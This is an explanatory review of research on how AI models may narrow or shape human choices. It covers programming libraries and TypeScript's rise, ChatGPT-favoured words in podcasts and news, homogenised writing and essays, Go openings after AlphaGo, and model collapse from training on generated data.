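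This is one experienced programmer's account, not a controlled comparison. As Willison acknowledges, it also doesn't resolve the problem of defaults, because an agent that can learn a new tool may still never suggest it. The main obstacle for a new tool may now be that it is overlooked, rather than poorly supported. Programmers who already know about the tool would have little trouble using it, but beginners who accept the first suggestion might never encounter it.

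Some tool makers now respond to part of this by publishing "skills", files of instructions that teach an agent to use their product. Prisma is one of these tool makers, although Claude Opus 4.6 never chose Prisma in Ong and Vikati's test. A skill helps once someone has installed it, but that person has probably already chosen the tool.

### Do people who use AI try fewer libraries?

Daniotti and colleagues studied what programmers end up using, which these tests of models don't show. They tracked the Python libraries that GitHub users tried as their AI use changed. They examined 31 million functions from 2019 to 2024, counting a function only if a commit changed more than 80% of its lines. To estimate whether AI wrote a function, their detector converts it into a list of numbers that reflects its words, its comments and how data move between its variables.

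Because the detector makes mistakes, they corrected its results with this formula:

AI share = (flagged − false alarms) / (caught − false alarms)

Here "flagged" is the percentage of all functions that the detector marks as AI-written, "false alarms" is the percentage of human-written functions it marks, and "caught" is the percentage of AI-written functions it marks. With the rates from the earlier example (5% false alarms and 90% caught), a detector that flags 24.6% of functions implies an AI share of (24.6 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 23%.

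The estimates for the end of 2024 were:

| Country | AI-written share of new or substantially changed Python functions |
|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% |
| Germany | 24.3% |
| France | 23.2% |
| India | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15.4% |
| China | 11.7% |

In the United States, people who had just joined GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, compared with 28% for the most experienced users. If an assistant's default choices influence beginners most, the people most open to that influence also used AI the most.

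Daniotti and colleagues also studied libraries, again by comparing US programmers with their earlier selves. Going from no AI use to 30% was associated with using 2.2% more libraries that were new to the programmer and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. It was also associated with about 3% more combinations that nobody in the data had used before, but with no significant increase in libraries that nobody had used before.

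This is evidence against the simplest form of the worry, that programmers who rely on AI fall back on a few familiar tools. It doesn't prove that AI caused the extra exploration, because someone who starts an unfamiliar kind of project may need new libraries and also ask AI for more help. Daniotti and colleagues found no significant link in data from before 2022, when most apparent AI use was detector error. This makes a fault in the detector a less likely explanation for the link, but it doesn't rule out new projects as the cause.

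Programmers can also try more libraries individually while their choices as a group become more concentrated. Suppose four programmers each use a different library, and an assistant then leads all four to add NumPy. Each now uses two libraries instead of one. But the chance that two randomly chosen uses involve the same library rises from 25% to about 31%, because NumPy accounts for half of all uses. Daniotti and colleagues measured how many new libraries each person tried, not whether people tried the same ones.

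The increase in combinations that were new to everyone is harder to reconcile with narrowing, since it means AI users did not merely repeat one another's projects. But adding one library to a project that already uses ten creates ten new pairs, so a single popular library can produce many combinations that nobody has used before.

The data also end before coding agents became common. According to GitHub figures reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026), agents opened more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A programmer who accepted an AI-written function in 2024 probably still chose most of the project's libraries, but an agent that builds a whole project may choose all of them.

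Download counts from package registries, the services that distribute libraries, could show whether a few libraries are taking a larger share. The vale.rocks essay suggests comparing changes in system prompts with trends in downloads, but warns that other influences may hide any effect. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a library, because automated tests can install it thousands of times. A better measure would be the share of new projects that use each library, with agent-built projects counted separately. If concentration rose only in the agent-built projects, any overall increase would come from including those projects in the total rather than from a change in people's own choices.

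### The rise of TypeScript

Surveys show no obvious narrowing in programming languages. In Stack Overflow's survey of more than 30,000 people, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), the ten most-used technologies were mostly the same as before, with JavaScript at 62% and Python at 58%. Rust moved up to 12th among languages, even though the older models that Twist and colleagues tested never chose it. But a survey that asks which languages people use can miss a change in how much they use each one.

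GitHub's figures changed more. In the title of its 2024 annual report, *Octoverse*, GitHub credited AI with making Python the top language. A year later the top language was TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers can state what type of data each value should hold, such as a number or text. TypeScript's number of contributors grew by 66% to 2.63 million, according to Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub's #1 Programming Language in 2025*. Python's grew by 48% and was only about 42,000 lower.

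Python did not increase its lead, which suggests that models' tendency to choose it did not determine what people used. That tendency may still have helped, since Python gained 850,000 contributors. Many TypeScript users build websites, where Python is not a direct substitute, so both languages could grow without one displacing the other.

GitHub attributes some of TypeScript's rise to AI. In GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development*, Idan Gazit, who leads the company's long-range research group, says AI has begun to influence which technologies people choose to build with. One reason could be that a type checker can catch mistakes before anyone runs the program, such as when a model gives text to a function that expects a number. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) describes types as a safety net for code that people didn't write themselves. On this account,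 programmers chose TypeScript for a practical advantage, because it made AI-written code safer, and not just because models used it by default.

There are several other explanations:

- TypeScript was already gaining users before AI coding tools became common, because types also help teams of people find mistakes in large projects.
- Some popular web frameworks set up new projects in TypeScript unless the programmer chooses otherwise, so a person can start using it without an assistant's influence.
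- JavaScript programmers can switch gradually, because most JavaScript code also works in TypeScript. Some of the growth may therefore be a change of habit within one community.
- GitHub counts contributors. If an agent writes TypeScript for people who would previously have written JavaScript or nothing at all, the count rises even if those people never learn the language.

GitHub also sells Copilot, so it benefits when people believe AI is reshaping programming. In its reports, GitHub credited AI with Python's success one year and linked AI to TypeScript's success the next. Both claims could be true, but an explanation that fits either result is hard to test with rankings alone.

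Following the same programmers over time would be more informative. If type safety explains the shift to TypeScript, programmers should switch as they hand more work to AI, and Python users should also add more optional types. If the frameworks' settings explain it, programmers should switch mainly when they start new projects with those frameworks, whether or not they use AI.

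## Do people keep a model's habits when it is not writing for them?

Unscripted speech shows people's own habits more clearly than published code does, because models write some of that code. Some of the words that ChatGPT uses unusually often became more common in unscripted conversation after its release, although the best known, "delve", later became rarer again.

### Why speech is a cleaner test

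Writers can paste a model's words into a document without learning them. For example, words that ChatGPT uses often have become more common in scientific abstracts, but that doesn't show whether the scientists' own vocabulary changed. Unscripted conversation is better evidence, because people choose most of their words on the spot.

Podcasts are a large source of such conversations, but some hosts read from scripts, which ChatGPT may have written. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tried to remove scripted episodes. The July 2026 version of their study began with 1.4 million English-language episodes from January 2017 to April 2026. They kept episodes with at least two speakers and some back-and-forth, then used a classifier to judge from the audio how spontaneous each one sounded. To train it,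 three people had rated 399 episodes, looking for signs of spontaneity such as hesitations and filler words.

This left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of talk. The classifier was about 90% accurate, so some scripted speech probably remained. The team transcribed every episode with the same software. YouTube's own transcripts showed a sudden rise in "um" from May 2020, which probably came from a change in YouTube's software rather than in how people spoke.

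### Scoring words for ChatGPT's preference

To find ChatGPT's favourite words, Yakura and colleagues asked three of OpenAI's GPT models to polish, improve or clarify scientific abstracts that people had written. They then compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after editing:

score = ln [ (p_GPT / (1 − p_GPT)) / (p_human / (1 − p_human)) ]

Here p_human is the share of original abstracts that contain the word, and p_GPT is the share of edited ones. If a word appears in 1% of the originals and 20% of the edited versions, its odds increase about 25-fold, from 1/99 to 1/4, and its score is ln 25, or 3.2. "Delve" scored highest, at more than 4. Other high-scoring words included "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase".

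Some of these words have several meanings. A raw count of "swift" in podcasts would include Taylor Swift and the programming language Swift, so the team used a language model to remove such cases.

### Building a synthetic control

A rise in "delve" after ChatGPT's release isn't enough to show influence, because the word might have become more common anyway. Yakura and colleagues estimated what would have happened without ChatGPT by building a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before the release. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The method chooses the weights that minimise the squared differences between the word and the mix over the six years before the release:

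Σₜ (yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼxⱼₜ)²

In this formula, yₜ is how common the word was in month *t*, xⱼₜ is how common control word *j* was that month, and wⱼ is that control word's weight. The table shows a simplified example with two control words, each weighted one half. Each figure is the percentage of episodes that contain the word.

| | Two years before release | One year before | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
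| Control word A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Control word B | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Synthetic control | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Word of interest | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.95 |

The mix matches the word's use exactly before the release, so it provides an estimate of the word's use afterwards. The actual use is 1.95%, which is 50% above the estimate of 1.3%. The real analysis used logarithms of the usage percentages.

The control words don't need to be similar in meaning to the word being studied. The largest parts of the control for "delve" were "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%) and "convey" (16%). The researchers excluded the 20 words closest in meaning because, if people had started to say "delve" instead of "explore", a control that contained "explore" would have fallen and exaggerated the gap. They also chose only words that ChatGPT neither strongly favours nor strongly avoids.

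A gap could still appear by chance, so they ran a placebo test, treating each of the 100 control words in turn as if it were the word of interest. For "delve" and each control word, they divided the size of the gap after the release by its size before. "Delve" had a larger ratio than all 100, so its p-value was 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest the test could give.

### What happened to "delve" and similar words

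Use of "delve" clearly rose above its control in science and technology podcasts, but the evidence from other kinds of podcast was weaker. The table shows the gap between the word and its control, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
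| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sample not limited by topic | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The rise of "delve" in science and technology shows was about the same size without the ten shows that used the word most, so a few enthusiastic hosts didn't cause it. The later fall below the control is less certain, and in science and technology the 15% shortfall is small enough to be due to chance.

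Of the 36 words with the highest ChatGPT scores (the top 1% of those studied), 28 began to gain on their controls faster after the release than before, and 13 of these changes were statistically clear. The other eight slowed or fell, two of them clearly. On average, the 36 words gained about 7% a year relative to their earlier trend, compared with about 1% for all the words studied. Words that ChatGPT tends not to use did not become rarer, so people seem to have adopted some of its characteristic words without otherwise moving toward its vocabulary.

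A second placebo test replaced ChatGPT's release date with 28 earlier dates. The average change in the use of the 36 words was close to zero for those dates and grew only at the real one. This makes it unlikely that use of the words was already accelerating for another reason.

The main weakness is that ChatGPT may also have changed how often people use the control words. The measured gap would be too small if it made them more common and too large if it made them rarer. Yakura and colleagues point out that the gap would still show that words ChatGPT overuses have gained on words it neither overuses nor underuses.

 

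The podcasts also can't show how each speaker picked up the words. Some may have got them from using ChatGPT, and others from emails or conversations with colleagues. The results cover only English spoken by people who choose to talk in public.

### An experiment with one conversation

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change the words someone uses. Each person chatted by text with a chatbot to work out which of six pictures it was describing, then described the right picture aloud. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs, such as "cup" and "mug" or "fix" and "repair". They chose at random which word each person saw, so existing preferences can't explain the results.

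During the 12 rounds of the game, people used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot and still used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. The rest of the time, they mostly used neither. When they finally had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

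Only 15 of the 496 people noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. The others could hardly have been copying it on purpose.

This is direct evidence that people adopted the chatbot's words, because it wasn't supplying them in the later descriptions. But the experiment took place in a single session, so it can't show whether the habit would last until the next day. The later task was very similar to the game, and people may have kept using words that had just worked there. The word pairs were also everyday synonyms, so switching between them took no effort.

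### Why "delve" became rarer again

The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, possibly because newer models stopped favouring the word. When GPT-3.5 Turbo edited abstracts, it multiplied the odds of "delve" appearing by about 380. The figure was about 100 for GPT-4 Turbo and 40 for GPT-4o. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used the word slightly less than people did.

Another possible reason is that people began to avoid the word. By 2024, "delve" had become widely known as a sign of AI writing, and speakers may not have wanted to sound like a chatbot. Avoidance fits the timing better, since GPT-4o still strongly favoured the word when the fall began. It would also explain why use may have dropped below the control, since people who merely stopped seeing the word should return to their old level. Both causes may have contributed, though, especially after GPT-5 came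 out.

A habit learned from a model is therefore not necessarily permanent, though it may last longer if nobody recognises where it came from. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than their controls, even though GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words that marked earlier models. Speakers may now use these words habitually, or they may still encounter them in older text and in the output of other companies' models.

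### One source with many listeners

A chatbot can talk to millions of people, while an ordinary speaker influences only a few. Yakura and colleagues simulated this difference with 2,000 speakers, each linked to about six others. At first, about 10% preferred a certain word. At each step, a random speaker usually copied a random neighbour's preference. In 0.5% of steps, the speaker instead ignored the neighbours and had a 10% chance of preferring the word.

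The researchers then added a hub that always used the word and linked it to between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers. The hub spread the word much further than a single ordinary speaker who also always used it. The word also reached speakers with no link to the hub, who copied it from their neighbours.

A simpler calculation shows what drives this result. A speaker with six neighbours and a link to the hub copies the hub one time in seven. If the hub reaches 10% of speakers, it therefore accounts for about 1.4% of all copying. If everyone mixed evenly, the word's share would settle at about:

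(h + 0.1e) / (h + e)

Here *h* is the share of copying that comes from the hub and *e* is the share of steps in which someone starts afresh. With *h* at 1.4% and *e* at 0.5%, the word's share rises from 10% to about 77%. If *e* were 5%, it would reach only about 30%. The hub's influence therefore depends heavily on how strongly people are pulled back to their old habits, and Yakura and colleagues assumed that strength rather than measuring it. Their simulated speakers also never avoid a word because it sounds like the hub, so the model can't reproduce the decline of "delve".

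### A smaller study of unscripted speech

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found a similar but weaker pattern. The study compared 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Using the same shows in both periods reduces the risk that a change in the mix of podcasts explains the result.

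Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, five of them significantly. Six became rarer, two of them significantly. Overall, use of the words rose by about 23%, while use of a comparison group of synonyms rose by 3%, which was not significant. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, close to Yakura and colleagues' estimate, but the increase was not significant because speakers used the word only about 30 times in the earlier period and 50 in the later one.

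The two studies found different trends for some words. "Crucial" rose relative to its control in Yakura and colleagues' podcasts but fell by 25% in Anderson and colleagues' sample. That sample is smaller, and individual shows can affect its results. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so its guests and topics had more influence on the later figures.

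Anderson and colleagues do not say what caused the change. Some of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and "align" may have risen because people were talking about aligning AI with human values. Their study supports the finding that speech changed, but Yakura and colleagues' controls and experiment are much better evidence that AI contributed.

### Learning from machines on purpose

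People seem to pick up a chatbot's words without trying, but players of the board game Go set out to learn from machines. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround the most territory. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Professionals then began to train with similar programs. They can't use these programs in official matches, so their moves there show what they have learned.

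*PGD* (2022), which describes a large collection of professional Go games, reports that players chose the moves AI programs recommend much more often after 2016. The increase was greatest in the first 50 moves, which are easier to imitate than later ones. Matching moves alone don't prove imitation, because a player who improves for any reason will find more of the best moves. But *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that suggests access to AI mattered. Players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while Go players in the Korean army, who couldn't use them, did not.

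Players also tried more new opening moves after AlphaGo, and the quality of their moves improved, according to a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues reported in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025). Novelty and uniformity can increase together. If 100 players all adopt the same new move from a program, their games differ from earlier games but become more like one another.

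Beheim measured variety directly, using the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. The measure was the effective number of openings, which is 4 if players use four openings equally often and close to 1 if nearly everyone uses the same one. This number was lowest in 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose moderately after AlphaGo appeared. Openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level.

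The first two moves are a coarse measure, however, and play could converge later in the game. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, which found that play had converged onto fewer patterns. Cerioli and colleagues' own analysis found that professionals now leave more connected parts of the board unsettled at once, as strong programs do. But this trend began around 2008, well before AlphaGo.

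After AlphaGo, play became more novel for a time and closer to the programs' style. The variety of first moves did not fall, but the evidence on later moves points toward more uniformity. Beheim also found that the earlier decline in variety accompanied a shift from many small groups of players to a few large ones. Better connections between people can therefore make a practice more uniform without AI.

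Go players also have a reason to keep what they learn, because a better move helps them win. A programmer gains no such advantage by switching from max_length to maxLength. Go is therefore a better guide to how people might adopt a model's useful techniques than to how they might adopt its arbitrary conventions.

### From speech to code

Choosing between `num_items` and `item_count` is much like choosing between "cup" and "mug", because both options work and people rarely think hard about which to use. A programmer may also see a model's preferred names hundreds of times, whereas each of the chatbot's words came up in only four rounds of the experiment. If repetition is what makes people keep using a word, models should be able to influence the names programmers choose in the same way.

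But people in the experiment had to pay attention to the chatbot's words to find the right picture. The results for speech therefore apply better to programmers who read and edit a model's code than to those who only check that it works.

Programmers also have more time and guidance than speakers. They can revise a name, copy the style of the surrounding code or follow a reviewer's advice. Someone could pick up a model's habit without showing it in a project with strict rules. Speech has no equivalent of snake_case, so the results are better evidence about which words people choose than about how they join them.

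Avoidance may also do less to remove a model's habits from code than from prose. "Delve" was easy to notice because people had rarely used it before, but few readers would take max_length as a sign of AI. Even if programmers started avoiding a name, it could remain in their projects for years, because changing it can break other people's programs.

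## Does work done with AI help become more alike?

Stories, essays and ideas that people produce with AI help tend to be somewhat more alike than those they produce alone. The size of the effect depends on the task and on how much people leave to the model. Almost none of the evidence covers what people do after they stop using AI.

### Better stories that resemble each other

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone. A second group could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Nobody could copy and paste the ideas.

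Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Stories from the group with up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher than unaided stories for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which meant how suitable and publishable a story seemed. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand gained the most. The most creative writers did about equally well with and without AI.

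The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used embeddings to score each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small on the full scale, but they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of the unaided stories' scores, which was only 8.1 points.

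Writers stayed fairly close to the ideas they received. This makes stories more alike only if different writers receive similar ideas, which is likely when they all use the same model. In the experiment, GPT-4 also received the same request for every writer on a topic. People who word their own requests might get more varied ideas.

### How each writer can gain while variety falls

Stories can each be rated more novel while the collection as a whole becomes less varied. Suppose four people writing alone produce stories about a shipwreck, a mutiny, a treasure map and a giant squid, and readers give each story 4 out of 9 for novelty. With AI help, each story gets a 6, but all four are about a city under the sea.

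A reader who sees only one of these stories can't notice the loss. In the experiment, each reader saw at most six stories, two on each topic, so repeated ideas would have been hard to spot.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person benefits from a choice that leaves the group worse off. A writer who gives up AI loses the higher rating but hardly changes the overall variety. The dilemma might be weaker in a real market, though. If readers grew tired of underwater cities, a writer would gain by writing about something else.

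### The average effect across 19 studies

The broadest recent evidence is *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis of 61 results from 19 studies. Each study compared work people did with AI to work they did without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as *d* = 0.334, so AI-assisted work was about a third of a standard deviation more alike than unaided work.

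This effect is small. If similarity scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a random piece of AI-assisted work would be more typical of its group than a random unaided piece is of its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The result held up in several checks, and a tendency to publish only positive findings didn't explain it.

The effect was stronger when people had to find ideas for a specific problem than when the task was very open. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives improving public transport as an example of a specific problem and listing uses for a paperclip as an example of an open task. A specific problem has fewer sensible solutions, so people may rely more on what the model suggests. The studies mostly involved text, and there was too little research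 on music to say whether the same applies there.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger loss of diversity, of 0.86 standard deviations. The two meta-analyses combined different sets of studies, and de Rooij and Biskjaer could include work published up to early 2026. The average seems to depend heavily on which studies are included, so neither figure is a reliable guide to any particular task.

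### When a model rewrites finished text

Asking a model to polish a text can make its style more ordinary even if the ideas stay the same. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied this as part of a project covering more than 880,000 texts. They took 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 research papers from arXiv, all written before ChatGPT's release, and had three models rewrite them. All three models are now old.

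The researchers scored the complexity of each text's language and compared the variance of the scores, a measure of their spread, before and after rewriting. They report statistically significant reductions of 21% to 50%. The table shows the changes for two of the requests they tried.

| Model | Request | arXiv papers | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro | Correct the grammar | −18% | −24% |
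| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Correct the grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3 70B | Correct the grammar | +23% | −24% |

The 16% fall and the 23% rise were not statistically significant. The changes also look larger in variance than in standard deviation, which is on the original scale. A fall of 21% to 50% in variance is a fall of about 11% to 29% in standard deviation.

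Rewriting also hid some clues about the author. Sourati and colleagues trained software to predict traits such as age group, gender and political affiliation from people's original texts, then tested it on the rewritten versions. Its score for age group fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected by chance. Its scores for the other traits fell by 0.05 to 0.07 but stayed above chance. Software trained on unedited text might do worse on edited text of any kind, which could explain part of the drop.

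These tests show how models change people's writing. They can't show how models affect the writers themselves, because the writers had finished their texts before ChatGPT existed and took no part in the rewriting.

### Trends in published writing

Sourati and colleagues separately tracked the variance of writing complexity from 2018 onward in Reddit stories, arXiv abstracts and local news from the website Patch. The variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. It had already been declining in the arXiv abstracts, but the decline became almost three times as steep. Only the news articles showed a clear sudden drop at the release.

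The researchers also tested whether adding AI use in earlier months improved predictions of later variance compared with using past variance alone. It did for arXiv and Reddit but not for Patch. The Reddit result is less reliable than it looks, because the test used 20 months of past values for both AI use and variance, which meant estimating about 40 effects from 83 months of data.

The three collections include texts that models wrote or edited, so the composition effect could explain the decline.

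Wording can also become more varied while ideas become more alike. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues found this in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, which compared personal statements by 372,793 US college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. In the rewriting tests, by contrast, the meaning stayed much the same while the style became more uniform. The difference may arise because some people ask AI to polish a draft, which leaves its ideas in place, while others ask it for something to write about. Like the other trends, the change in college essays doesn't show how applicants write without AI.

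### AI-favoured words in 34 languages

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, tested whether words that AI models overuse have become more common in news writing. The first step was to find those words in each language. Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021, cut each one in half, and had GPT-4.1-mini write a new second half. Each word's score compared how many of the model's endings and how many of the original endings contained it:

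score = ln [ (model count + ½) / (human count + ½) ]

In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the original ones, so its score was ln(5,180.5 / 16.5), or 5.75. Adding 0.5 to each count avoids division by zero. The model overused similar words in many languages. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among its 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

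Juzek then counted how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. These words became more common in 26 languages and rarer in eight, with an average increase of 15.1%. As a control, Juzek also counted 20 words in each language that the model and people used about equally often, and these became 4.5% less common on average. In ten languages with data back to 2012, the increases after 2022 were larger than the modest changes in earlier years.

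The control words make it less likely that a general change in the news collection caused the rise. But they weren't required to follow the same trend as the overused words before ChatGPT, as the words in Yakura and colleagues' synthetic control were. A change in topics could also explain part of the rise. For example, "revolutionize", one of the English words, might become more common whenever newspapers write more about new technology.

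Some news articles are AI-written, so the counts can't show whether journalists picked up the words themselves. A rise in the average use of these words also doesn't prove that articles became more alike. Juzek cites a 2025 study of English news by Fitterer and colleagues that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenisation.

### Indian writers moved toward American writing

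When two groups become more alike, one may account for most of the change. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. Each person wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, then emailed a boss to ask for two weeks' leave as a writing exercise. The researchers randomly chose who would see suggestions from GPT-4o while typing.

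This produced four groups: Indians and Americans, each with and without suggestions. The two groups without suggestions showed how people from each country wrote on their own, so the researchers could check whether suggestions made the two countries' essays more alike and which country's essays had changed.

The suggestions led Indian participants to write more like Americans, both in what they wrote about, such as which foods they chose, and in how they wrote about it. They described their own food and festivals more as a Western outsider might, and with less cultural detail. The suggestions also improved Americans' productivity more than Indians', probably because they fitted what Americans wanted to say.

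This is a loss of variety between countries, so a study of only one country would miss it. People using built-in suggestions also have little chance to correct the problem, because they can't tell the model about their background as they could in a chat.

The experiment was small, with 24 to 36 people in each group. Some of the American style was in words that GPT-4o suggested and participants accepted. The study shows that GPT-4o's suggestions changed the essays, but it didn't test whether Indian participants later wrote differently without the suggestions.

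### A specific request can change the result

The wording of a request can determine whether AI revision makes essays more or less alike. For *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini revise each of 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the US Electoral College in three ways. One request asked only for a better essay, another asked for stronger arguments, counterarguments and clearer logic between paragraphs, and the third told the model to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored all the essays on several features.

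The table shows how much the variance of the scores changed from the original essays.

| Feature | "Improve" | Specific instructions | "Rewrite in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between ideas and paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Departure from standard structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between general claims and examples | +36% | +41% | +31% |

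The clearest loss of variety was in how well the essays held together. When AI was simply asked to improve them, the weakest third rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5, while the strongest third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. Much of this uniformity came from improving weak essays, which most teachers would welcome.

The specific instructions nearly doubled the variance in depth of argument, while the other two requests cut it by about half. This held for both essay topics, but the increase in movement between claims and examples appeared only in the essays about cars.

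A wider spread of scores doesn't mean that the essays made more varied arguments, because a score for depth doesn't show which points an essay makes. GPT-5's scores may also differ from a human reader's. No students took part in the revisions, so nobody could reject a change or ask for another version. The study therefore measures how a model changes finished essays, not how students' thinking changes.

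### Planning and revising preserve more variety than reviewing

Which part of the work a person does also matters. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided story writing into a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, did each step. They measured a story's diversity as 1 minus its average similarity to other stories written from the same prompt under the same conditions.

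Stories written entirely by people had an average diversity of 0.53, compared with 0.19 for those written entirely by AI. But readers rated the AI stories as more creative (5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.35).

The researchers then gave people one role and left the rest to AI. The final stories' diversity was:

- 0.40 when people did the revising
- 0.36 when a person wrote the plan
- 0.28 when a person wrote the draft
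- 0.21 when people only reviewed the story

First versions of the stories were about equally varied whether a person had written the plan or the draft. Over the two AI revisions, diversity fell less with a human plan (0.04) than with a human draft (0.08). The AI tended to reword stories but keep their main events, so a plot that a person had planned was likely to remain.

Human reviewers made little difference because the AI often ignored their advice. This may not apply directly to programming, where a code reviewer can block a change until someone fixes it. But if planning works the same way in programming, people who decide how a program should be organised before an agent writes it would preserve more variety than those who only comment on the result.

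People also made one another's stories more alike. In the all-human chains, diversity fell by 0.11 between the first draft and the final version. In one case, a reviser changed a draft that had strayed from the prompt so that it followed the prompt again. Editing therefore normally reduces variety somewhat, with or without AI.

### Does the effect last after people stop using AI?

A few of the studies in de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis gave people a new creative task after they had used AI. Their work on that task remained more alike, which suggests that the effect can continue after people stop getting ideas from the model. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary because it comes from so few studies.

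Researchers have compared the effect to fixation, in which seeing an example limits the ideas people have afterwards. Someone could keep thinking along the same lines in the next task because of fixation, without having formed a lasting habit. A second unaided task several weeks later would help distinguish fixation from habit.

The podcast study is better evidence that a change can last. The July 2026 version includes episodes up to April 2026, and some of the words ChatGPT uses especially often were still unusually common in the latest ones. But the study measured which words people used, not whether their ideas became more alike.

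## What happens when model-shaped human work trains the next models?

If people keep some of a model's habits, the code they publish can carry those habits into the training data of later models. Code written by a model can also enter the training data directly. For example, if an agent names a function `get_user_count` and the project is published on GitHub, a later model that trains on it learns from another model's output. But if a programmer who has used the agent for a year starts writing such names by hand, a later model that trains on the programmer's code learns from a person influenced by a model.

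Researchers have studied training on model output, or self-training, much more than the feedback loop through people. The two need different remedies. A developer could in principle remove the agent's function from a dataset by filtering out AI-written code, but this would leave the programmer's function in place because it is human work.

### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem with self-training widely known. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. They tracked perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely text fragments. Perplexity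 rose from about 20 to 28 when the researchers kept none of the original articles. When they included a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance got only slightly worse.

In the decline called model collapse, a model first loses rare content. Later, its output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data.

Chance alone can cause the early losses. Suppose one function in 1,000 follows an unusual naming style, and a model that uses the style with exactly that probability writes 1,000 functions for the next dataset. On average one will use the style, but about 37% of the time none will. The next model is then trained on no examples of it. If this process repeated forever, only one style would survive, and each style's chance of surviving would equal its original share.

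In large datasets, chance takes a long time to eliminate common options. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the expected number of rounds until only one option remains grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. With two equally common styles and a million examples, this would take on the order of a million rounds. Chance is therefore mainly a threat to rare conventions.

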